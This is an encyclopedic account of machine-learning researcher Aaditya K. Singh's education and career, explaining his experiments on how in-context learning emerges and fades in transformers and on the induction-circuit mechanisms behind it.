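# Aaditya K. Singh: education, research career and main publications

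## Education, early research and career

Aaditya K. Singh is a machine-learning researcher who studies how neural networks acquire abilities during training. He earned degrees in computer science and neuroscience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote his doctoral thesis at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research centre at University College London. Most of his best-known papers concern transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models. With colleagues at the Gatsby Unit and the AI company DeepMind, he showed that a transformer can acquire the ability to learn from examples in its input and then lose it if training continues long enough. He has also published on arithmetic in language models and the selection of training data, and he contributed to Meta's Llama 3 models.

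Singh writes on his homepage that he is interested in "building and better understanding safe AIs", meaning systems that extend what people can reason about and help them with scientific work. His papers on in-context learning belong to the "understanding" part.

### In-context learning and the puzzle of GPT-3

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. It consists of a stack of layers, and the parts of those layers that matter most for Singh's work are the attention heads. An attention head lets one position in the sequence draw on others. From the current position it computes a vector q, the query. From each position i that it can read, it computes two more vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The share of attention that goes to position i is

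aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vector with which the network represents a token. The shares add up to 1. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, passes the average through one more matrix and adds the result to what the network already holds for the current position. Queries and keys therefore settle where the head reads, and values settle what it copies from there. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, his doctoral thesis, points out a convenient consequence of the addition: each head in a layer makes its own separate contribution, so a researcher can study heads one at a time.

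The matrices in this computation contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training often takes thousands or millions of small corrections before a network does anything reasonable. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, but the model can still learn, in another sense, from its current input.

A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is using a fact that training stored in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. In-context learning means picking up a rule from the input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, the input might be a list of film reviews in which favourable reviews are labelled "bar" and unfavourable ones "foo", ending with a new, favourable review that has no label. The usual meanings of "foo" and "bar" don't help, so a model that answers "bar" has learned the rule from the list.

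Researchers had built networks that could do this before 2020, but they had designed the training to produce it. In 2016 Adam Santoro and colleagues trained a network on sequences of labelled images, reshuffling the labels for each new sequence but keeping them consistent within it. Memorising which label went with which image was useless, so the network had to learn to work out the pairings from the sequence itself.

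In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model that they had trained only to predict the next token of text, most of it from the internet, without reshuffling any labels. The model could nevertheless solve unfamiliar language tasks after seeing a few worked examples in its input. This was puzzling because words mostly keep their meanings from one document to the next, so a network might be expected to rely on stored knowledge, and the training objective did not explicitly require it to learn how to learn. The model's size made the puzzle harder to study, since few groups could afford to retrain such a system repeatedly with altered data. Singh suggests that this need for scale is probably why the ability remained so poorly understood. He and his colleagues looked for the same behaviour in much smaller transformers.

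### MIT, 2017 to 2021

According to his curriculum vitae, Singh spent one summer working on category theory at the consultancy Metron and another on computational physics at the US Naval Research Laboratory before he entered MIT in September 2017. As a student, he did internships in software engineering, satellite image analysis and, at Citadel Securities in 2019, quantitative finance. That autumn he taught on MIT's graduate machine learning course and led sessions for more than 40 students. He left MIT in June 2021 with bachelor's degrees in computer science and engineering and in brain and cognitive sciences, and a Master of Engineering.

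Singh did most of his research at MIT in his last year, in the InfoLab, a group at the university's computer science laboratory. Boris Katz supervised him, and he also worked with the neuroscientist Ila Fiete. His master's thesis from that year, *Deep Attentional Modulation for Zero-shot Learning in Object Recognition* (Singh, 2021), is about how a system can handle something new with very little information, a problem close to the one he later studied in language models. People can recognise an object after seeing a few examples of it (the few-shot case) or after only reading a description (the zero-shot case). Artificial networks did much worse at both because they tended to overfit, fitting the scant data too closely and generalising badly.

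Most existing methods trained a network to extract visual features, froze it, and then used a simple linear step to connect the features to each new category. Others retuned the whole network on the few examples. Singh tried an approach between these two, modeled on top-down attention in the brain, in which a goal or an expectation adjusts how the brain processes what the eyes take in. This lets one visual pathway serve a vast number of concepts. Others had already found this kind of adjustment useful for answering questions about images, and Singh applied it to recognizing new objects.

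The benefit depended on the task. When the network had only descriptions of new categories, modulation deep in the network could be critical for distinguishing unseen categories from familiar ones. For example, a network trained on horses and given a description of a zebra has to avoid classifying the zebra as a horse. When the network had a few examples, modulation also helped distinguish the new categories from each other. Singh submitted the thesis in June 2021 for the Master of Engineering in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. That year he also studied whether a variant of the Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory, could be used for few-shot learning.

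Singh's curriculum vitae also describes him as a "core contributor" to an InfoLab project relating recordings from inside the human brain to features of language. This description fits *Brain Treebank*, a dataset that was not published until 2024. Wang, Yaari and colleagues (2024) recorded from ten epilepsy patients aged 4 to 19 at Boston Children's Hospital while they watched Hollywood films. Clinicians had implanted the electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, and chose their positions solely on clinical need. Over 26 viewings of 21 films, the team collected 43.5 hours of recordings from 1,688 electrodes, during which the patients heard 223,068 words in 38,572 sentences. The most similar earlier dataset they cite used a six-and-a-half-minute film.

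A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. For this one, software produced the first version and annotators corrected it. They adjusted the start and end of every word against a picture of the sound, because the neural signal changes within milliseconds. A single annotator spent a year correcting the grammatical markings.

In natural film dialogue, many things vary at once. The first word of a sentence may also be louder than the rest, or may coincide with a cut to a new face. To separate these effects, the team labeled each word with 16 features, including brightness, volume, pitch, part of speech and surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model, in this case GPT-2, gives a word based on the words before it, so less expected words have higher surprisal. After the team controlled for all sounds and images, 244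 electrodes (about 16%) still responded to the onset of words. A word's position in its sentence significantly predicted activity at 235 electrodes, and at 114 of them the effect remained in a stricter test that controlled for every other feature.

Timing also differed between regions. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the start of a sentence from a quarter-second of brain activity. It performed best about 100 milliseconds after the onset in the temporal lobe and about 300 milliseconds after in the frontal lobe. Part of speech, the only feature highlighted in Singh's curriculum vitae, gave weaker results. It was a significant predictor at 69 electrodes, but the difference between nouns and verbs did not remain significant at any of them after all the controls.

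The findings come from a small and unusual group of patients. Each patient saw a film only once, and the patients chose different films, so the team could not average over repetitions and had trouble comparing patients' brains. Singh is third of the paper's thirteen authors, with affiliations at both MIT and the Gatsby Unit. The term "core contributor" does not specify how much of the recording, annotation or analysis he did.

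### DeepMind, 2021 to 2022

Singh interned as a research engineer at DeepMind in London from June 2021 to April 2022. He joined the Grounded Language team, led by Felix Hill and Jane X. Wang. Grounded language is language tied to something outside the text, such as an image.

He led a five-author project there that took its idea from Dixit, a board game in which a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess the picture. *Know your audience* (Singh, Ding and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training method. A speaker model describes a target image, and two pretrained listener models each use the description to try to pick out the target from a set of other images. The speaker earns a reward when one particular listener succeeds and the other fails.

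The second listener gives the speaker a reason to adapt its descriptions to its audience. With a single listener, any accurate description would do. Because the other listener's success counts against the speaker, it gains nothing from a description that both understand, and has to find something that one listener knows and the other does not. For example, if one listener saw in colour and the other in greyscale, mentioning that the car is red would help. The speaker has to discover such a difference from the rewards alone, without sample descriptions to imitate.

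To build the speaker, Singh and his co-authors connected a large language model to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. They joined the two with an adapter, a component that uses attention to pass visual information to the language model. Training this adapter was enough to make the speaker's descriptions vary with the listener while remaining in natural language. The paper appeared at EACL 2023, a European conference on computational linguistics. According to Singh's homepage, other researchers used the same type of adapter in concurrent work and found it useful for captioning images.

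The comparison with human players is limited because the speaker in *Know your audience* adapted through further training, which stored its knowledge of its audience in its weights. A person can change a clue on the spot after learning something about the other players, which looks more like in-context learning than in-weights learning.

Singh's other project at DeepMind was a larger study of which properties of training data make in-context learning appear. Stephanie Chan led it, and Singh lists himself among six collaborators who suggested experiments, gave feedback and helped with the writing. He had a smaller role in this project than in the other, but it set the direction of his doctorate.

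### The Gatsby Unit, Meta and the doctoral thesis

Singh had started his doctorate at the Gatsby Unit in September 2021, during the internship. His supervisor was Andrew Saxe, who works on the theory of learning in brains and machines. When the internship ended, Hill agreed to become his co-advisor, and they continued to meet weekly. Chan and Andrew Lampinen, who had mentored Singh at DeepMind, also remained collaborators.

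Singh's thesis on in-context learning began as a side project. In the acknowledgements he thanks Saxe for putting up with his side projects, "including the one that turned into this thesis". At the Gatsby Unit he also worked on Sudoku-type puzzles. People carry high-level concepts from one such puzzle to the next, and he wanted to find algorithms for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that could do the same. His focus seems to have shifted in the first half of 2023. According to his curriculum vitae, he spoke about concept formation in puzzles in January, and by May he was presenting the emergence and disappearance of in-context learning to a group at DeepMind.

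From June to December 2023 he was a research scientist intern at Meta. He first worked on pruning computer code from training sets in Ari Morcos's data curation team, then joined the team building Llama 3. He also continued to teach at the Gatsby Unit, and wrote new problem sets on probabilistic methods and on deep linear networks, simplified neural networks whose learning can be analysed mathematically.

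The thesis is dated 24 August 2025. Its main chapters are based on four conference papers, and Singh describes who did what in each. Chan led the first, from 2022. Singh and Chan jointly led the second, on the disappearance of in-context learning, and Singh made the original observation. He led the third and fourth, on the circuits behind in-context learning and why it appears and disappears. For both, he credits himself with the ideas, analysis, code, methodology and writing, with Chan and Saxe as supervisors.

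He dedicated the thesis to Hill, who died in December 2024. Singh writes there that his experience of machine-learning research had been "mixed" before they met, and that Hill was different for "caring about ideas and good research over papers".

Singh's thesis also links this research most plainly to the interest in safety on his homepage. He argues that if an ability can appear in training and later fade, then as developers scale up their models the "desirable abilities they currently possess are not guaranteed to persist". He presents this as a possible danger, and the experiments behind it used networks far smaller than commercial language models. He also hopes that methods from neuroscience will make the study of AI more rigorous and its development safer. His example, which draws on both halves of his MIT education, is a technique for controlling chosen activations in a network during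 training. He modelled it on optogenetics, the use of light to switch neurons on and off.

### After the thesis

It is less clear what has happened since. The thesis is evidence that Singh completed a dissertation for a PhD, but in Britain an oral examination comes between submission and award, and there is no direct confirmation that UCL has awarded the degree. Singh's homepage still describes him as a doctoral student under Saxe and Hill, but the newest papers on it are from 2024, so the text seems to predate both Hill's death and the thesis.

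He has continued to publish with Saxe's group. ML Anthology's index page of his papers, *Singh, Aaditya K*, includes a 2026 ICLR paper that compares in-context learning with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. This too is weak evidence about where he works, because the project may well have begun in the last months of his doctorate. In his thesis, he thanks two of his co-authors on the paper, Basile Confavreux and Jin Hwa Lee, for collaborating with him during those months.

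Singh may have moved to industry. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, published on 7 August 2025, ends with an alphabetical list of several hundred contributors that begins with "Aaditya Singh". The list also includes the names DJ Strouse, Kushal Tirumala and Yu Yang, and Singh has written papers with people of all three names. But it gives no affiliations or biographies, and at least one other researcher called Aaditya Singh publishes on computer vision. Without a statement from Singh or OpenAI, his present employer remains unconfirmed.

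## Experiments on when in-context learning appears and fades

Ordinary text is uneven in ways that most training sets for image recognition are not. A rare name may be missing from thousands of documents and then occur ten times in one, a pattern researchers call burstiness. A few words are extremely common while most are rare, and many words change meaning with context. Stephanie Chan and her colleagues at DeepMind, including Singh, suspected that this unevenness helped explain why GPT-3 had developed in-context learning without being trained for it. They tested this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) by training small transformers on artificial data and varying these properties one at a time.

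### A task with two solutions

Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The network received eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label it had to predict. Santoro's 2016 experiments had reshuffled the labels for every sequence, but Chan and colleagues kept each character's label fixed throughout training, so the network could solve the task by memorising the labels.

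Some sequences, called bursty, also allowed a second solution. The query's character appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. Another character also appeared three times, so the network could not simply give the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the team drew all the characters at random, and the query rarely had a match.

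Both solutions give the same answer on a bursty sequence, so accuracy in training doesn't show which one a network is using. The team therefore tested for them separately:

- The in-context test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four examples of each, and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence. Only the examples could reveal the right label. Guessing would succeed half the time.
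- The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but left the query's character out of the examples. The network had to rely on its memory. Guessing would succeed about once in 1,600 attempts.

The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the network did on the in-context test and the worse it did on the in-weights test. But burstiness was not enough. When 90% of sequences were bursty, a network trained on only 100 characters did not learn in context. One trained on 1,600 characters did, and the ability was stronger still with 12,800, which the team produced by rotating and flipping the originals. With more characters, each one comes up less often and is harder to memorise. (Some characters look the same when flipped, so a few images in the largest set had more than one label, which may have exaggerated its effect.)

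The team was surprised to find that variation among images of the same character encouraged in-context learning. When every character had just one image, the network memorised the labels and in-context learning disappeared. It returned when the team added random noise to the images, and as the variation increased, the network needed fewer bursty sequences to develop it. Variation makes it harder to match the query to an example, but Chan and colleagues concluded that it hampers memorising even more.

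In all these experiments, networks that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other, whereas large language models can do both. The team got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the character with frequency rank x is

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

When α is 0, all characters are equally common. When α is 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 12,800 characters and α = 0, the network learned only in context. At α = 1, it memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from examples. With stronger skew, it could no longer learn in context.

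Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipfian distribution with α close to 1, which matches the best value in the experiments. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that the best value may depend on how the network is trained. The balance was also imperfect, because the network never memorised the rarer characters at any value of α. At α = 1, it did well in context mainly when the team counted only its preference between the two labels in the examples. When it could choose any label, it often gave one that was not in the examples.

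The architecture mattered as well. The team trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on the same data. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence item by item and carries forward a running summary. Each of the three designs was trained at two depths with 15 training settings, for a total of 90 runs. No recurrent network beat chance on the in-context test. The transformers did at least as well as the recurrent networks on the in-weights test, so a preference for memorising doesn't explain the recurrent networks' failure. The networks were only roughly equal in size, although the paper describes them as matched. The 12-layer transformer had 831,479 parameters, while the 12-layer LSTM, the more sophisticated recurrent design, had 627,959. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, since a two-layer LSTM only about 10% smaller than its transformer counterpart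 also failed.

### A hundred times more training

Chan and colleagues had trained their networks for 500,000 steps. In some runs, the network began to learn in context and then shifted towards memory. This was unsurprising when some of the data was not bursty, because copying from the examples cannot solve those sequences. When all the data was bursty, in-context learning seemed to last.

In the 2022 results, in-context learning seemed either never to appear, to appear briefly or to persist. Singh suggested that these might be one process running at different speeds, and that in-context learning might also fade in the apparently stable cases with more training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by training networks for up to 50 million steps.

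Their standard network had 12 layers and represented each item in the sequence with a vector of 64 numbers. It trained on 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, and every sequence was bursty, so the network could always find the answer by copying from the examples. At first, accuracy on the in-context test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing. It peaked some time after the earlier study had stopped, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. Meanwhile, the network answered 100% of its training sequences correctly, and its training loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, kept falling. Monitoring the loss alone would therefore not have revealed the drop in in-context accuracy.

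Even when every answer is right, the loss can still fall because it also depends on confidence. It equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so an increase in p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.010. Singh suggests in his thesis that memory may eventually allow greater confidence on this task. To use the examples, a network has to recognise that any of 20 drawings matches any other, whereas to use memory it only has to connect each drawing to one label. Copying a label from the examples may be quicker to learn roughly but harder to perfect.

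The network was not memorising whole sequences, since more than 10²⁷ were possible and 50 million steps of 32 sequences each cover only 1.6 billion. (The paper gives 640 million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) But it saw each of the 32,000 images hundreds of thousands of times.

In a further test, the team swapped the labels of two familiar characters, so that the examples and the network's memory gave opposite answers. Networks trained on 1,600 characters never followed the examples more than half the time. Those trained on 12,800 did for a while, then reverted. In another test, the query's character was again missing from the examples, but its correct label appeared next to a different character. Accuracy was higher than on the ordinary in-weights test, so the networks were using labels in the context to help recall stored answers. This was an early sign of the hybrid strategy that Singh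 later identified in the circuits.

### What changed the decline

Making the network deeper did not consistently help in-context learning. An 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and the ability declined at about the same rate at all depths.

The effect of more data on in-context learning depended on what was added. Increasing the number of drawings per character from 10 to 20 raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Increasing the number of characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. Singh and colleagues also compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times and the other with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with more characters, and the very high variation among drawings of the same character in the other dataset weakened it.

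When the training data followed a Zipfian distribution with exponent α = 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly. This suggests that the balance Chan and colleagues had found in 2022 was a temporary stage in training. At α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.

To get closer to language, the team replaced the drawings with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA models. An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. They grouped similar embeddings into 3,200 classes of five, such as the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and Espagne. In-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner than with the drawings, and it was transient on all eight datasets built this way. From some random starting points, it never emerged. The task was still to match items with labels, so only the inputs resembled language.

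The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding the squares of the network's weights to the loss. A moderate penalty kept in-context learning from fading throughout the training runs, but the networks then learned little or nothing in their weights. With too strong a penalty, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed. Singh and colleagues found only one effective way to keep both abilities, which was to stop training at the right time.

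They suspected that the two strategies were competing for limited space in the network. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider networks, which represent each item with a longer vector. To check whether width simply improves in-context learning, the team also trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which makes reduced competition the better explanation. The team also penalised large weights in one part of the network at a time. The decline slowed when they penalised either the layers that process each item separately, where earlier research had located stored facts, or the component that encodes the images. Penalising the attention layers did not prevent the decline. This evidence is indirect, and Singh's later experiments on circuits showed that the strategies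 also help each other.

### Replications and a rational account

Other groups soon found similar effects, and Singh's thesis cites reproductions in settings from modular arithmetic to natural language. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduced the 2022 findings on training data in a minimal network with only attention layers. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop paper, studied how in-context learning fades using Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before.

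A more ambitious attempt to explain it came from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the fading in three settings: guessing the mix of balls in an urn, fitting straight-line relationships and classifying items. In each setting they drew a number of tasks, D, from a much larger range of possible ones and trained a transformer on those. They then compared its predictions with those of two ideal statisticians. The memorising one assumes that the current task must be one of the D training tasks and works out which. Its prediction is

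M(next | context) = Σ p(task | context) · p(next | task, context)

where the sum covers the D training tasks. The generalising one, G, does the same calculation over the whole range of possible tasks, so it can also handle new ones. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the transformer behaves like a mixture of the two:

prediction = w · M + (1 − w) · G

Here w is the probability that a rational learner would give to the memorising strategy. It depends on how well each strategy has fitted the data so far and on each one's complexity. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but it requires storing all of them. Early in training there is too little evidence to justify that complexity, so the simpler, general strategy dominates. As training continues, the advantage in fit accumulates until memorising takes over. With only three adjustable numbers, this model predicted the transformers' outputs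 almost perfectly throughout training. It also predicted, and experiments confirmed, that the time before the general strategy gives way increases more than proportionally with D.

This explains why in-context learning appears at all if training will eventually replace it, which the 2023 paper had left unanswered. The account does not depend on competition between circuits, but both explanations could be right, one about why the switch is advantageous and the other about how it happens inside the network. The L2 result is also consistent with this account, because it suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights and is simpler in that sense. The effect of width is harder to reconcile with it. Memorising should be easier in a wider network, which would suggest an earlier switch, but Singh's wider networks kept in-context learning for longer.

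*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also challenges Singh's broader claim that in-context learning is generally transient and that the data only set the pace. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on varying numbers of Markov chains. With an intermediate number, the network learned a general method but later replaced it with memorisation, which they interpret as overfitting. The general method lasted longer as the number of chains, K, approached a threshold K*. Its lifetime grew roughly as 1/(K* − K)², so halving the distance to the threshold made it last about four times as long. They hypothesise that above the threshold the network cannot store the chains reliably and generalises indefinitely.

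A finite training run cannot show whether something never happens or happens extremely slowly, but the pattern makes a real limit plausible. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a later paper by Singh and his co-authors, reports a setup in which in-context learning persists. It seems safer to say that in-context learning can fade under a wide range of conditions than that it always fades.

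### Other ways of using context

The ability that disappeared differed between these studies. In the urn and Markov chain experiments, even a memorising network uses its context to identify which familiar task it has been given, but it loses the ability to deal with new tasks. Whether this counts as losing in-context learning depends on the definition.

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues define in-context learning very broadly. Andrew Lampinen led the paper, and Singh contributed through discussion and feedback. They argue that some kind of in-context learning arises whenever earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts. More precisely, the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence so far must do better than the best one that sees only the current item and its position. Learning from labelled examples is then a narrow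 special case. A language model also uses context when it follows an instruction, plays a role, continues a series of numbers, or even works out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big".

Results from experiments with labelled examples therefore can't be assumed to hold for other forms of in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues think that different forms may share circuits, so damage to one might affect others. But they cite a study which found that learning a task from instructions and learning it from examples involve mostly different attention heads. A model might lose some of its ability to learn arbitrary labels and still follow instructions well.

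In *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) treated in-context learning and fine-tuning as two learning algorithms. They gave medium-sized pretrained models new tasks either through examples in the input or through fine-tuning, and tracked how the models' biases and internal representations developed. In-context learning preserved rich representations of the inputs. The study did not test whether the models' in-context learning would have faded with longer pretraining.

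Two other studies of fine-tuning come closer to that question. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan et al., 2025), a theoretical study led by a different Chan, found that fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts could produce in-context and in-weights behaviour similar to that seen in small models. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning, without examples in the input, made four large language models worse at in-context learning. Including suitably varied examples preserved a stable mixture of in-context and in-weights learning. So further training can weaken in-context learning in large models too, at least when in-context learning is of little help with the new data.

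### The warning about scaling

Singh's warning that current abilities may not survive further scaling covers both building bigger models and training them for longer. His experiments give more reason to worry about longer training. Greater depth made no consistent difference, and greater width helped. The LLaMA models whose embeddings he used have vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, compared with 64 in his standard network, but they also have to store far more information.

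Because small models are cheap to run, developers often train them on far more data than would be the most efficient use of the training budget, a practice known as overtraining. Singh and colleagues point out that this relies on the assumption that an ability will last once it has appeared, which their results contradict. They suggest that nobody had yet documented the problem in large language models because language has a large vocabulary and Zipfian word frequencies, both of which delayed the decline in their experiments, and because developers commonly use a form of regularisation in training.

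These protections might only delay the disappearance of in-context learning, or they might put large models beyond a threshold like the one Gibson and colleagues propose. The experiments on small networks can't show which is true, but they give developers a reason to test in-context learning repeatedly during training, since the ability may disappear while the training loss keeps improving.

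## Interventions on circuits and mathematical models of training

The training experiments showed that in-context learning fades. For the next two papers, Singh studied the network's circuits to find out what changes inside it when this happens. Both papers start from the induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and linked to in-context learning in 2022.

### The induction circuit

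Suppose a transformer receives the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B are characters and 0 and 1 are their labels, and has to give the label of the last A. As Singh explains in his thesis, the circuit does this in five steps across two layers:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. From the 0, it attends to the first A.
2. The head copies what it finds there. The position of the 0 now holds both the label 0 and the information that A came before it. The position of the 1 holds the label 1 and the information that B came before it.
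3. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the last A. It forms its keys from the information about preceding items, and its values from the labels.
4. The query matches the key at the position of the 0, so the head attends there.
5. The head copies the value, 0, to the output.

The same circuit can continue a repeated passage of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example "ABCAB", where the circuit finds the earlier B and predicts C.

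### Why the loss drops suddenly

Induction circuits tend to appear abruptly during training, along with a sharp drop in the loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines this in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained it on the character-labelling task with two examples per sequence, and reshuffled the labels for each sequence so that only in-context learning could solve the task. With 50 characters and five labels, a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

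The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the context, which is right half the time. It stayed at that level for a while before the loss suddenly fell and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network could also handle characters and pairs of labels it had never seen.

A plateau like this can arise when several parts have to work before any of them is much use. Suppose that success requires the product abc to reach 1, and that a, b and c each start at 0.1. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², the learning signal for a (how fast the loss falls as a increases) is

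(1 − abc) · bc

This is about 0.01 at the start, because b and c are both small. The signals for b and c are equally weak, so each factor holds back the other two. Clamping c to 1 raises the signal for a to about 0.1, and clamping b as well raises it to 0.9. If the unclamped factors change at a rate equal to their signals, the times differ greatly:

| Clamped to 1 | Initial signal for a | Time until abc reaches 0.5 |
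|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| b and c | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With nothing clamped, *abc* is only 0.008 at time 5. It then rises quickly, although each factor has been growing all along. With *b* and *c* clamped, *a* approaches 1 exponentially, without a plateau.

The toy model in the paper uses three vectors instead of three numbers, and compares every product of their entries with a target:

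L = ½ Σ (aᵢ\* bⱼ\* cₖ\* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The starred letters are the target values, and the sum covers all combinations of i, j and k. In this model, clamping one vector likewise shortens the plateau, and clamping two removes it. Singh and colleagues also proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size ε in a good direction reduces the loss only in proportion to ε³, compared with ε² with two vectors, so each additional part that has to work makes the plateau harder to leave.

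### Clamping a real network

To find what a, b and c correspond to in the real network, the team had to supply perfect versions of some of the circuit's computations and watch the network learn the rest. Singh's software does this by overriding chosen activations at every step of training, much as neuroscientists use optogenetics to test what chosen neurons cause.

The team clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. Networks with different random starting points store the same information in different internal directions, so a second layer learned much faster from a fully trained first layer that shared its starting point than from one that did not.

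The experiments narrowed the circuit down step by step. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous item made little difference. Supplying everything that the first layer contributes shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000, but it was still abrupt. When the team supplied perfect matching, so that the network had only to learn copying, the loss fell smoothly. When they supplied perfect copying, a short plateau remained, and it largely disappeared once they supplied the first layer's work too. They concluded that three subcircuits have to develop together:

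- The previous-token subcircuit attends to the preceding item and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
- The matching subcircuit compares the query with the keys (step 4 and the relevant part of step 3).
- The copying subcircuit carries the label to the output (step 5 and the rest of step 3).

Researchers had already suspected that the first two mattered, but many had assumed that copying was easy. The division is imperfect. The last of these loss curves was closer to exponential but not fully so, and the first-layer clamp made the task a little easier by keeping apart information that the network normally mixes.

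Even so, the subcircuits helped explain why some data delays the drop. Adding characters slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that induction heads might therefore form later in language models with large vocabularies, but they did not test this.

Researchers usually study how a circuit forms by tracking a progress measure, such as how strongly a head attends to the right label, over a normal training run. This can mislead when parts of the circuit depend on each other. In the toy model, a researcher could take saved versions of the network, set b and c to their final values in each, and measure how well a performs. Performance would still change suddenly, because b and c slowed a's learning during the original run. Clamping b and c from the start of training shows how a learns without that effect. In the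 real network, a progress measure for copying also changed suddenly, although the network learned copying smoothly when the team clamped everything else.

### Heads that back each other up

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The network was still about 98% accurate when only the strongest head was active. Its accuracy was about the same when only that head was removed, because the weaker heads together made up for the loss. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so a researcher who removed one head at a time might wrongly conclude that most of them did nothing.

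The task did not require the duplication. When the team kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, the network still learned, but more slowly, whichever head they chose. The first layer also had redundancy, with three previous-token heads that each supplied one or more induction heads.

The team also considered whether later heads form to correct the first head's mistakes, but found mixed evidence. For example, one head was right on 75% of all sequences but on only 72% of those that the strongest head got wrong, which suggests that the two heads tended to fail on the same sequences.

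### The strategy that replaces in-context learning

In the 2024 experiments, networks could solve the task only by in-context learning. In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh et al. returned to a task that networks could also solve from memory. The data had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each, and each character's label never changed. Each sequence again had two examples, one of which always showed the same character as the query. In-context learning appeared and then faded, as it had in the larger networks of 2023.

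Ordinary in-weights learning did not replace in-context learning. Even after much longer training, accuracy on the in-weights test was only 0.08%, against 0.008% for guessing. That test leaves the right label out of the context, whereas every training sequence had included it. The team therefore used the 2023 test in which the right label appears beside a different character. For example, if A had always had the label 24 in training, the network might see "B 24 C 31 A", where the right answer is 24. The network chose the right one of the two labels 98.7% of the time.

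Singh et al. call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, or CIWL. The weights store the link between A and 24, but the network uses it only to choose among labels present in the context. To test which strategy determined the network's answers, the team again swapped the labels of two familiar characters. The answers matched the examples at first, but later in training they matched the links stored in the weights. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance between them shifted.

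The second layer hardly changed during this shift. Its heads still matched the query with a position and copied the label from there. But first-layer heads that had attended to the previous item now attended to the current position. Singh et al. believe, but could not confirm directly, that these heads learn to turn each label into a typical representation of its character. The second layer could then match A with 24 as it had once matched A with "preceded by A".

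CIWL thus shares the matching and copying subcircuits with in-context learning and replaces only the previous-token subcircuit. Swapping layers between networks from different stages of the same run supported this. Earlier networks behaved much as before when the team gave them the final second layer, except those from the very start of training. Later networks returned to the earlier behaviour when given an earlier first layer.

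### Why in-context learning comes first

The shared parts help explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the team reshuffled the labels so that only in-context learning could work, a network trained from scratch stopped improving for a long time. It learned quickly when it started with the trained second layer of a network that had ended up using CIWL. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire when part of the circuit it needs had already formed for a competing strategy.

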